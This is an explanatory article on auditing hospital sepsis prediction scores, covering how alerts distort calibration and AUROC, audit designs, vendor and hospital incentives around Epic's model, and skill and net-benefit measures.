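An audit compares a score's predictions with patients' outcomes, but clinicians who see a high score may change those outcomes. If they treat a patient early and the treatment works, the predicted event does not occur, and the audit records a false prediction.

### How a useful alert comes to look like an error

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of sepsis without early treatment, and a vendor's score correctly gives each of them 20%. The hospital sends an alert for any score above 15%, staff treat every patient with an alert, and early treatment halves the risk.

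| Stage | Predicted risk | Patients treated early | Sepsis cases | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run before launch | 20% | 0 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Score goes live | 20% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Vendor recalibrates, using the live records | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Recalibrated score goes live | 10% | 0 | 200 | 2.0 |

The vendor looks good during the silent run, when the score isn't helping anyone, and bad once the alerts are preventing 100 cases. An auditor who takes the O:E of 0.5 at face value will report that the score predicts twice the true risk. The vendor then recalibrates to 10%, which matches the live records. But 10% is below the alert threshold, so the alerts stop and cases rise back to 200. The next audit will show that the score underestimates risk, and the vendor will return to 20%.

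No prediction could pass this audit while the alerts are live, because a prediction above 15% leads to a 10% event rate and any other prediction leads to a 20% rate. The O:E can stay at 1 only if staff ignore the alerts. An auditor who rewarded the vendor for matching the average event rate would therefore be rewarding it for stopping a treatment that works, even though the vendor had only made the simple correction that usually improves a score.

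*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) calls this "naive" updating and studies what happens when a vendor does it repeatedly. The paper assumes that treatment increases smoothly with the score. The predictions end up swinging between two values if, near the point where predicted and actual risk would match, each extra percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by a point or more. If doctors respond more weakly, the predictions can settle on a value that matches the actual risk after doctors have acted on it.

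A stable prediction can still be a bad guide to treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat more intensively as the score rises, the score could settle at 30%. Doctors would then treat moderately, the patient's risk would stay at 30%, and audits would find the score accurate.

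Successful treatment also makes a score look worse at ranking patients. Score A gave 100 of 1,000 patients a 25% risk and the rest 1.67%. If treatment halved the risk of the 100, its AUROC would fall from 0.77 to 0.68. If treatment cut their risk to 1.67%, the AUROC would be 0.50, the same as for Score B, which gives everyone the same prediction. An auditor with only the live data could not tell a score that had helped clinicians prevent every avoidable case from one that contained no information.

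Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published model that uses health record data. They changed the records of a share of flagged but untreated patients to show a treatment, then erased the event for a share of these patients who had gone on to have it. As they raised both shares towards 100%, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model did not change. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that most of the remaining events were in patients with low scores.

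The effect is probably much smaller for today's sepsis alerts. At Ochsner Health, nurses confirmed signs of sepsis in 237 patients after an alert, but staff started the treatment protocol for only 39. Even if the protocol halved those patients' risk, the 237 would have only about 8% fewer cases, so a correct prediction of 25% would be followed by an observed rate of about 23%. Feedback also cannot explain the inflated scores at Minnesota and Mass General Brigham, because both came from silent runs, in which clinicians did not see the scores.

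### A harmful score that ranks patients well

The opposite can also happen, when a score harms patients and its ranking appears to improve. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this occurs. They consider a model that gives each patient a probability of an outcome, and doctors who treat only the patients whose probability is above a threshold. They use two definitions:

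- **Self-fulfilling:** the model's AUROC after launch is at least as high as before.
- **Harmful:** a group of patients has worse outcomes than it had under the previous treatment policy.

The proofs assume a simple setting in which the treatment and outcome are each yes or no and the model uses a single yes-or-no patient characteristic. Before launch, doctors treated either everyone or no one. After launch, they treat only one of the two groups defined by that characteristic, and the proportions of the groups stay the same.

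In their example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who benefit.

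In a hypothetical example with 100 patients in each group, 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months when everyone gets radiotherapy. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, but without it only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive. Under the new policy, 20 more patients therefore die within six months. Yet an audit would find that the model's AUROC had risen from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

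A calibration audit would catch this, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But if the centre responded by recalibrating the model to predict 20%, the model would do well on both calibration and AUROC, and the low prediction would seem to justify withholding the treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which the treatment was beneficial on average and had moderate effects, with odds ratios no more extreme than 2.5. Some models were still harmful, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The setting is artificial, but doctors do use predictions this way. In small cell lung cancer, for example, some prognostic scores are intended to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment.

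For an alert about a harmful event such as sepsis, the direction reverses. If doctors previously treated nobody and now treat the high-risk group, a fall in AUROC means that the alerts helped and a rise means that they did harm. Score A's fall from 0.77 to 0.68 fits this rule. But hospitals already treated many patients with suspected sepsis before they had alerts, so the rule doesn't directly apply to them. The researchers recommend it only for checking afterwards whether a score launched without proper testing did harm.

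They also suggest that successful alerts could help explain disappointing results such as Michigan's 2021 audit of version 1, but the alerts would have had to be remarkably successful. The model flagged 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. For its true sensitivity to have been 60%, the alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 more cases, or about two-thirds of all flagged cases, counting those prevented.

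### Whether a score that stays calibrated is useless

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' most surprising result is that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is "not useful for decision-making". The proof, in the 2023 preprint of the paper, is short. Write μ₀(x) for the event rate among patients with characteristic x before launch, and μ₁(x) for the rate after. If the model's prediction for these patients matches both rates, then μ₀(x) = μ₁(x). The difference between the rates is

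μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) = (change in treatment for x) × (effect of treatment for x)

so one of the two factors must be zero. Either doctors treat these patients as they did before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

The proof assumes that each predicted risk corresponds to only one kind of patient. But a sepsis score draws on dozens of inputs, and patients with very different conditions can get the same score. If treatment lowered the risk from 20% to 10% for half of them and raised it to 30% for the other half, the score would stay calibrated even though treatment helped some patients and harmed others. The total number of events would not change, though, so part of the result still holds. If the mix of patients stays the same and nothing else changes their risk, a score that is calibrated both before and after clinicians act on it has not reduced the total number of events.

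In practice, other things change too. If a hospital began to admit sicker patients, whose untreated risk was 40% instead of 20%, and the alerts halved that risk, a prediction of 20% would be correct both before and after the alerts were introduced. The alerts would be preventing 200 cases per 1,000 patients, but the audit would show no change in calibration.

"Not useful" also means only that using the model does not improve the predicted outcome. Suppose the cancer centre had instead withheld radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours. Their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them. A sepsis score that helped doctors stop unnecessary antibiotics could likewise stay calibrated and be useful.

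The result also depends on the care the score is compared with. When a vendor trains a score on patients whom doctors were already treating, the score estimates the risk "under current care" (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025, *The Risks of Risk Assessment*). If that score stays calibrated after launch, it has not improved on the care in the training data, which may have been good. For example, if a hospital trained version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on records from years when version 1 was sending alerts, and version 2 stayed calibrated, it might be achieving exactly as much as version 1 did.

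A score trained on treated patients becomes dangerous when doctors read a low risk as a reason not to treat. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model, meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, that predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of the problem. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during follow-up, so a low predicted risk may partly reflect treatment that similar patients received later.

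Adding treatment as a model input doesn't solve this. A New Zealand model for cardiovascular disease includes whether a patient takes blood pressure medication. For one 75-year-old woman who smokes, it gives a five-year risk of 15% with the medication and 11% without. The risk is higher with the medication because doctors prescribe it to people who already have health problems that the model doesn't include, not because the medication causes the extra risk. Antibiotic orders raised version 1's sepsis score in the same way.

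Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to estimate each patient's risk with and without the treatment under consideration, and to state which treatment conditions a prediction assumes. An auditor would then know whether to compare a prediction of 20% with the event rate with or without treatment. Vendors are under little pressure to do this. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that TRIPOD+AI does not require researchers to report how treatment prompted by a score might affect the score's performance.

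### When an alert creates the diagnosis

Alerts can also make a score look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics as well as organ dysfunction, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics.

Suppose a hospital counts patients as sepsis cases if they have organ dysfunction and their doctors order cultures and start antibiotics. An alert fires for 100 patients, 15 of whom would have met this definition without it. Another 10 have organ dysfunction from another cause, such as heart failure. Because of the alert, their doctors order cultures and start antibiotics as a precaution, so these 10 also count as sepsis cases. The PPV rises from 15% to 25%, and a score that gave the 100 patients an average risk of 25% would look perfectly calibrated. The AUROC rises too, because similar patients with low scores get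 no cultures and don't count as cases.

This error can also hide the effect of treatment. If early antibiotics prompted by the alerts kept 10 of the 15 real cases from developing organ dysfunction, the audit would again count 15 cases, because the alerts also added 10 false ones. The alerts would appear to have changed nothing.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated the accuracy they measured, but they give two reasons to think the effect was limited. The sepsis rate after the launch of version 2 did not differ significantly from the historical rate at any site. Version 1 had also already been sending alerts at all four sites, and the only change to the workflow was which model triggered them.

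Comparing the sepsis rate with that of a historical period can rule out a large new inflation, but not a modest one. At Michigan, the model flagged about 807 of the 1,345 sepsis cases. If the alerts had created a tenth of those 807, they would have raised the sepsis rate from 3.9% to 4.1%, a difference that a comparison with a historical period of the same size would probably not detect. The error in PPV would also be small, with a true value of about 12% instead of 13%. If the alerts had created a quarter of the flagged cases, the comparison should have shown it.

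The comparison is less informative because version 1 was already sending alerts. As the team argues, this makes a sudden change in doctors' behaviour less likely, but any extra diagnoses version 1 was already causing would be part of the historical rate. The total could also stay stable if prevented cases offset extra diagnoses. Counting only the scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order doesn't help, because an alert that prompts the order comes before it.

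### Ways to audit a live score

Wong and colleagues write that this problem has "no standard solution", citing *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025) by Ansari, Baur, Admon and Karandeep Singh. Hospitals have several partial solutions, each with drawbacks.

The simplest remedy is to run the score silently, testing it before clinicians see it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists what a hospital can measure this way, including discrimination, calibration, net benefit, the number of alerts and performance in subgroups. Because clinicians don't see the score, it can't prompt treatment or extra diagnoses that would distort the results. Silent testing delays any benefit from the alerts, and its results describe only the test period. A hospital that replaces an existing score may not be able to run both silently, as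 happened at Wong and colleagues' four sites.

**Withholding scores from random patients.** After launch, a hospital can continue the silent run for a small, randomly chosen group of patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this group a holdout set and propose that vendors update the score using only its outcomes. High-scoring patients whom doctors chose not to treat can't replace a random group, because the doctors had a reason for their choice.

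Patients in the holdout set lose whatever benefit the score brings. If a hospital withheld scores for 5,000 stays to collect 200 sepsis cases, and Score A's alerts would have halved every flagged patient's risk, the alerts would have prevented about 60 of those cases. Ansari and colleagues consider this a serious ethical problem once clinicians rely on a score as part of standard care.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that it can be unethical not to have a holdout set, because an inaccurate score then affects everyone. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total cost of their approach grows in proportion to N^(2/3) for N patients. Eight times as many patients means only four times the cost, so the cost per patient is lower for large health systems than for small hospitals. The ethical objection to a holdout set is strongest when a hospital knows that its alerts work, and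 few hospitals have good evidence that their sepsis alerts do.

**Causal adjustment.** Ansari and colleagues propose a way to avoid withholding anything. The hospital estimates how many events the alerts prevented and adds them back:

corrected PPV = observed PPV − (effect of the score on the event rate) / (share of patients flagged)

The effect of the score is the total effect of treatment after launch minus its total effect before launch. Each total is the share of patients treated multiplied by the average change in their risk. Suppose the hospital using Score A treated none of these patients before launch and treats all 100 flagged patients afterwards, which halves their risk to 12.5%. The score then lowers the overall event rate by 1.25 percentage points. Because the hospital flags 10% of patients, the corrected PPV is 12.5% + 1.25% / 0.1 = 25%, which matches the flagged patients' risk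 without treatment.

The researchers tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the observed PPV by about 65%. The corrected values were close to the true ones in all four scenarios.

However, the simulation left out the method's main difficulty, which is that a hospital estimating the effect of treatment must account for every reason why clinicians treat some patients and not others. If clinicians tend to treat patients who look worse in ways the record doesn't capture, the treatment will seem less effective than it is, and the corrected PPV will be too low. The simulated patients had risk factors that only the clinicians could see, but those factors didn't influence whom the clinicians treated.

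The method also assumes one prediction per patient and that a score affects care only by triggering an alert. Epic's sepsis model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and a doctor may act on a score just below the threshold after seeing it in the chart. Ansari and colleagues say that the same approach can correct a calibration plot, but they don't show results for one, so the method is promising but untested for calibration audits.

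**Tracking patient outcomes.** A hospital can check whether fewer patients die or deteriorate after the launch, without assessing the predictions themselves. This measure comes closest to what patients care about, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it is weak evidence of the score's accuracy. An accurate score may fail to improve outcomes because clinicians don't trust it or because no effective treatment exists. Outcomes may also improve because of the season or another change in care.

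Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which a hospital randomly chooses which caregivers can see the score and then compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. If the software also calculates and stores scores for the other caregivers' patients, the hospital can check calibration on patients whose care the score did not influence. Such a trial is expensive, and detecting a modest effect on deaths would take far more patients than a calibration audit does.

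## What vendors and hospitals gain and lose from an audit

A vendor can correct inflated risks with very little work, but ranking patients better takes new inputs, better outcome data or a new model. Score C needed one correction per hospital. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began developing version 2 of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it eighteen months later, in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). Each hospital that adopts version 2 then has to train it.

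If hospitals chose scores by calibration alone, a vendor could just recalibrate its score and would have no reason to do the harder work of improving how well it ranks patients by risk. Choosing by AUROC alone would give the vendor a reason to improve the ranking but none to correct the predicted risks. American hospitals have mostly been shown AUROCs.

### What a buyer can see

Epic's information sheet for customers listed an AUROC of at least 0.76 for version 1, according to Healthcare Innovation. The Michigan researchers who measured 0.63 objected to vendors' reliance on "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that administrators could see the full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that its UserWeb site gave customers accuracy and training information, Fierce Healthcare reported. A hospital already using Epic's records system could therefore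 read the evidence before switching the model on, but outside researchers and rival vendors' customers could not easily compare it with anything else.

Version 2's figures have been almost as hard to find. Wong and colleagues cite a February 2025 online meeting with two Epic employees for its AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

Vendors also advertise lives saved. In 2021, Epic said that sepsis deaths at Prisma Health in South Carolina had fallen by 22% with its model, while Healthcare Innovation puts the reduction at 4%. Both could be right if deaths fell from about 18% of sepsis patients to 14%, a drop of four percentage points, or about 22% of the original rate. Neither figure measures how often the alerts were right.

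Contracts can discourage hospitals from publishing unfavourable audits. Some American health record vendors used to include clauses that discouraged customers from discussing faults in the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required vendors to drop most such restrictions to have their software certified, although they can still protect some intellectual property. Contracts did not prevent Michigan, Minnesota and the Houston hospitals from publishing unfavourable audits while they were Epic customers. There is no way to count the audits that were never done or published because of a contract or a cautious legal department.

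### Free models and paid adoption

Epic does not charge for its sepsis model, which runs inside the record that nurses already have open. A rival has to be better by enough to justify a separate price, a new contract and the work of connecting it to the record. The physician Robert Wachter describes the contest between AI start-ups and record vendors in these terms in *Damn it, they're good*, and asks when a built-in tool is good enough. One answer is in the headline of a 2026 STAT article, *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*.

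National figures fit this account. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, and 74% of those got at least some of it from their record vendor. Hospitals with Epic records were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than similar hospitals with other vendors. Epic's products may be better or easier to connect, so the gap does not prove that bundling shuts out competitors. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's modelling deserved more scrutiny because Epic both controls the app store and builds its own models.

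Epic has also paid hospitals to adopt predictive models. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) summarises a July 2021 STAT investigation. Under an "honor roll" programme launched in 2017, Epic gave health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms and making other technical upgrades. Glenn Cohen, a health law specialist at Harvard, criticised the company for not publishing the criteria or how it calculated the awards.

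Epic said the programme was voluntary and encouraged features that "help save lives". It said hospitals had to use a sepsis prediction model to qualify, but the model could come from another vendor or the hospital's own staff. Epic did not deny the payments in the reply that Becker's printed, but it did not confirm the $1 million figure, which comes from STAT's reporting.

Hospitals could choose among models, which weakens the charge that Epic was buying customers for its own sepsis score. But Epic's model was free and already installed, so it was the cheapest way for most hospitals to qualify. Neither the account in Becker's nor Epic's reply mentions a requirement to test the model. A hospital that switched off its only sepsis model because of an audit would presumably have risked its payment. These reports date from 2021, and Epic may have changed the terms since.

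### What an audit costs a hospital

The hospital needs staff who can extract the scores, define the outcome and match the two by time. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues wrote database queries for three definitions of sepsis and checked them against 35 patient records. In an editorial on the Michigan audit, doctors at the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente argued that health systems should pay data scientists to do this work, as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients.

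A hospital learns from an audit how much work the alerts will create. At the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases included in Wong and colleagues' study, version 2 would have flagged about 6,200 patients at Michigan in four months, or roughly 50 a day, about seven of whom had sepsis. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each patient's first alert, the work would take more than eight hours a day. At MetroHealth, the same calculation gives about 14 patients a day, three of them with sepsis. A manager could use these numbers to decide whether to hire a nurse, raise the threshold or leave the alerts off.

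A hospital that uses a sepsis score only to trigger alerts has little reason to pay for a calibration check. It can set its threshold by counting alerts and cases at each score, and it would flag the same patients if the vendor relabelled every score and the threshold with it. Calibration matters when doctors read the score as a percentage, when several hospitals share a threshold, or when a hospital wants to weigh the risk of sepsis against the harm of treatment.

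An audit also creates a record that lawyers may seek in a lawsuit. If a hospital learns that its score misses two-thirds of sepsis cases and changes nothing, the family of a patient who died could ask why. A hospital that never audited its score has no such record, but it would have to explain why it relied on a model whose weaknesses other hospitals had published. Federal and state laws protect some internal quality reviews from use in lawsuits, which reduces the legal risk of an audit. Publishing the results gives up some of that protection and mostly benefits other hospitals.

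### Medicare pays for treatment on time

SEP-1, a Medicare quality measure, scores hospitals on a sample of patients with severe sepsis. A case passes only if staff completed every required step, including measuring lactate, taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics within three hours. Patients with low blood pressure or a very high lactate must also get fluids.

Hospitals have reported SEP-1 since 2015, and a hospital that doesn't report its quality data loses a quarter of its annual Medicare payment increase. In 2023, Medicare decided to base some payments on the results too, through its Value-Based Purchasing programme, starting in fiscal year 2026. The programme withholds 2% of a hospital's basic Medicare inpatient payments and redistributes the money according to performance. SEP-1 is one of six safety measures that together make up a quarter of a hospital's score, so it accounts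 for about 4% of the score. For a hospital with $100 million in these payments, that is roughly $80,000 of the $2 million withheld.

Medicare payments tied to SEP-1, a measure of sepsis care, reward early detection and do not penalize false alarms. If an alert helps a nurse treat a septic patient within three hours, the hospital's SEP-1 result may improve. Patients without sepsis whom the nurse checks because of the same alert do not enter the measure, because Medicare samples only patients whose final diagnoses include sepsis. A hospital that cared only about SEP-1 would set a low alert threshold and accept the extra work. It would want a score that ranks patients well, but would gain nothing directly from accurate probabilities.

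Dutta and colleagues note that a proposed national measure of sepsis deaths uses a different definition, the Adult Sepsis Event. A mortality measure would give hospitals credit when their alerts save lives. Unless it adjusted well for how ill the patients were, it would also give hospitals a reason to find more mild cases, which lower the death rate.

### Which hospitals test their scores

A 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Tradeoffs (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that hospitals were more likely to test the models if they used them to predict inpatients' risks than if they used them for billing or outpatient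 follow-up.

Federal figures for 2024 are much higher, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, mostly because they include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Chang and colleagues put the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models at 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias in 2023, very close to Nong's figures, and at 71% and 57% in 2024. Hospitals are testing more thoroughly, but the share that test at all has barely changed. The study of the 2025 survey covered which tools hospitals used and where they got them, not whether they tested them.

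The 2024 shares differ greatly by hospital type. The three testing columns cover hospitals that used predictive AI and had checked all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
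| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Epic records | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other record vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals report the lowest rates of testing. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources were buying products "off the shelf" that might not suit their patients. For-profit hospitals report the highest rates, perhaps because a few large chains test centrally and answer on behalf of all their hospitals.

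Most hospitals with largely untested models belong to systems, because system hospitals are more numerous and far more likely to use predictive AI. About 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI without having tested most of their models (59% of the 37% that used it), compared with 21% of system hospitals. System hospitals outnumbered independent ones by more than three to one in the survey sample, so they made up roughly three-quarters of the hospitals with largely untested models. These counts include hospitals whose respondent did not know whether anyone had tested the models.

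Chang and colleagues gave "sensitivity or specificity" as examples of accuracy in their survey question, but neither measures calibration. A hospital could truthfully report that it had tested every model even if it had never compared a predicted risk with an observed rate.

### Whether public audits changed Epic's model

The main evidence that audits change vendors' behaviour is version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which Epic released after the Michigan audit of June 2021. Version 2 uses a clinical definition of sepsis, relies less on antibiotic orders and is trained locally, which addresses the main criticisms of version 1 almost point by point.

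The audit may not have prompted the upgrade. If Epic did begin work in February 2021, it started four months before the audit appeared. Epic told Becker's that the upgrade was part of improving its software, and did not credit the study. It also said that Sepsis-3, the clinical definition it now uses, did not exist when it developed the first model. That is plausible, since Epic built version 1 on data from 2013 to 2015 and an expert group published Sepsis-3 in 2016. But the definition was two years old when Epic released version 1.

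Epic could still have been responding to criticism. Michigan had switched off its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained, and Epic may have heard similar complaints from other customers long before a journal published anything. The audit came out fourteen months before version 2, early enough to influence its design. Customers' experience and published criticism probably shaped version 2, but the evidence doesn't show that the Michigan audit caused it.

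Epic's model and the company's claims about it have both become more reliable. For version 1, Epic reported AUROCs well above those that outside studies found. For version 2, it reported 0.83 to 0.86, which is consistent with the 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues measured at sites with local training, and with the 0.86, calculated per hospital stay, from Boston without local training.

Epic now cites outside audits to defend its tools. Patel and colleagues reported that several of these tools ranked patients less well than Epic had claimed. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson responded that most of the studies covered first-generation models, and cited the four-site study as independent validation of the current one. A vendor that expects its customers to audit a product has an incentive to make it good enough to pass.

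Hospitals' adoption of version 2 has been less encouraging. Epic said in 2021 that 170 customers used version 1. By May 2025, 125 organisations were live on version 1 and 78 on version 2. In August 2025, more than 100 still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2. Three years after Epic released a better model, at least half of the organisations using either version had not moved to version 2. The number of customers using an Epic sepsis model had probably also grown since the scandal, although some organisations may be counted twice because they kept version 1 running in the background.

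The switch to version 2 had sped up by then, with 17 more organisations moving in three months. At that pace, the last 100 would move by early 2027, though the slowest may have the most trouble switching. Some hospitals counted as version 1 users may get little from it, since STAT reports that doctors ignored its alerts or hospitals turned them off.

One likely reason for the delay is the amount of data needed to train version 2, for which Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 11,215 between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need almost three years to collect enough. Those two could use a model trained on the whole system's patients, but small independent hospitals have nobody to pool data with, so they are the least able to train version 2 as well as the least able to audit version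 1.

### Which measure moved the vendor

The Michigan paper criticised both discrimination and calibration, but every change Epic is known to have made in version 2 concerns discrimination or timing. The paper's headline findings were the AUROC of 0.63, the missed cases and the number of alerts. If Epic had mainly wanted to address the criticism of calibration, it could have rescaled version 1's scores for each hospital without building a new model.

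Version 2's scores still cannot be read as percentages, but this has done Epic little harm because reviewers have compared its tools on AUROC. The sepsis model's history therefore does not support the worry that audits push vendors to match the average event rate. Where public pressure had an effect, it improved how well the model ranks patients. But this is one product that drew national headlines, and a vendor might react differently if a regulator or large buyer set a maximum calibration error.

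### Who calibrates a locally trained model

Epic trained version 1 centrally, so it was reasonable to expect Epic to get the risks right. The hospital runs the training for version 2 and holds the outcomes, so only the hospital can check calibration on its own patients. At Mass General Brigham, neither Epic nor the hospital converted the scores into risks.

Epic has long left tuning and validation to its customers. It told MedCity News (2021) that the Michigan study had ignored the "required fine tuning" before a model goes live. It has told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses its own alert threshold, and in 2026 it said that the case for local validation matched its own guidance. This is good advice, since one formula cannot suit every hospital. It also lets Epic respond to almost any unfavourable audit by saying that the hospital may have tuned the model badly.

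A hospital can fairly take responsibility for calibration because it can correct miscalibration with its own data and a simple adjustment. It has much less control over how well the score ranks patients. If the AUROC is low, the hospital can retrain the model on more patients, but it can't change the inputs or the architecture, which Epic fixed.

Leaving calibration to hospitals also weakens the incentive to cheat. A vendor that never sees the local outcomes cannot easily adjust its predictions to match them, and a hospital that moved all its predictions toward the average risk would lose the alerts it wanted. The hospital has a different conflict of interest, because the staff who spent months training a model may also judge it. At Mass General Brigham, staff trained the model on patients from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024, so it could not score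 well by memorising its training data. Many hospitals have no separate team to check that staff keep the training and test patients apart.

### Audit tools that the vendor supplies

In 2024, Epic released seismometer, free open-source software that hospitals can use to test predictive models on their own records. It draws the usual performance charts, including a calibration curve, and compares groups of patients. Hospitals can use it for other companies' models too.

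Open-source audit tools would help most where there would otherwise be no audit. A hospital without a data scientist could get a calibration plot from software that someone else has written and tested. If many hospitals used the same code, their results would be easier to compare than those of published audits, which differ in almost every choice of method. Because the code is open, outside researchers can check it for errors or change it.

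Hospitals that use Epic's records already test more than others, but the tool is unlikely to be the reason. It was new when the survey ran, from April to September 2024, and Epic's customers are more often large hospitals that belong to health systems.

A vendor that supplies the audit software has a conflict of interest because it can set the defaults for the outcome definition, the time window, which patients to leave out, and whether to count stays or single predictions. It could make its product look three times as accurate without falsifying anything, since counting stays instead of single predictions had that effect in Boston. A hospital with no statistician would be the least likely to change the defaults.

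Open code does not remove this problem, because someone still has to prepare the table of scores and outcomes that the hospital feeds into the software. If Epic's staff or templates prepare it, the most important choices happen before the open code runs. It is somewhat reassuring that Epic switched to testing every prediction, which lowered the Deterioration Index's reported AUROC, but Epic made that change voluntarily and could reverse it.

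## Audit designs that would reward informative estimates

Audit software with fair defaults would still mislead a hospital if it gave top marks to an uninformative score. A good audit would need more than one measure to rank the four example scores and show how they differ. It would put A first and B last, because B gives everyone the average risk of 4%. It would also show that D is calibrated but less informative than A, and that C ranks patients as well as A but needs a correction.

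### Improvement over the average forecast

The scaled Brier score is a skill score, meaning that it measures improvement over a forecast that gives every patient the average event rate. In terms of the three parts of the Brier score, it is

skill = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A vendor's score gains skill by separating high-risk patients from low-risk ones and loses it by getting the risks wrong. Score B predicts the average risk for every patient and is the baseline for the comparison, so its skill is 0%. Score A has a skill of 13%, D has 5% and C has −6%.

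This ranks C behind B, as the plain Brier score did. An auditor can avoid that mistake by calculating skill before and after recalibration. C then rises from −6% to 13%, while D stays at 5% and B at 0%. The recalibrated figure measures how much information the vendor supplied, and the improvement measures how much skill a simple correction recovers. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues reported 47% before recalibration and 53% after it. The auditor should fit the correction on one set of patients and test it on another, because a flexible method such as isotonic regression can fit chance patterns and overstate skill.

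A vendor could inflate its score's skill by choosing a weak comparison. Score B would have a skill of 4% against a national event rate of 8%, only because it uses the local average. Skill also depends on the patient mix. Adding 1,000 emergency visits without sepsis, each correctly given a risk of 0%, would raise Score A's skill from 12.8% to 14.5%. Auditors can therefore use skill scores to rank products tested on the same patients, but not products tested at different hospitals.

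Skill can be calculated from the same data as a calibration audit, but small audits estimate it imprecisely. In an audit of 1,000 stays, Score A's measured skill could fall anywhere between about 5% and 20% by chance. A skill of 13% also doesn't establish whether nurses should use the score.

### Net benefit

Net benefit comes closer to answering that question. The hospital chooses a threshold t, the risk at which staff would act. A threshold of 10% means that they would check ten patients to find one with sepsis. They accept nine false alarms for each case, so a false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a case found. With TP true alarms and FP false alarms among N patients,

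net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

At a 10% threshold, Score A flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 25 of whom have sepsis, so its net benefit is 0.025 − 0.075/9 = 0.0167. This is equivalent to finding 16.7 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. A score is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of flagging nobody, which is always 0, and that of flagging everybody. A decision curve plots these net benefits over a range of thresholds.

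| Threshold | 3% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.0227 | 0.0167 | 0.0063 | 0 |
| Score C, uncorrected | 0.0103 | 0.0167 | 0.0063 | −0.0071 |
| Score D | 0.0206 | 0.0067 | 0 | 0 |
| Score B | 0.0103 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everybody | 0.0103 | −0.0667 | −0.2000 | −0.3714 |

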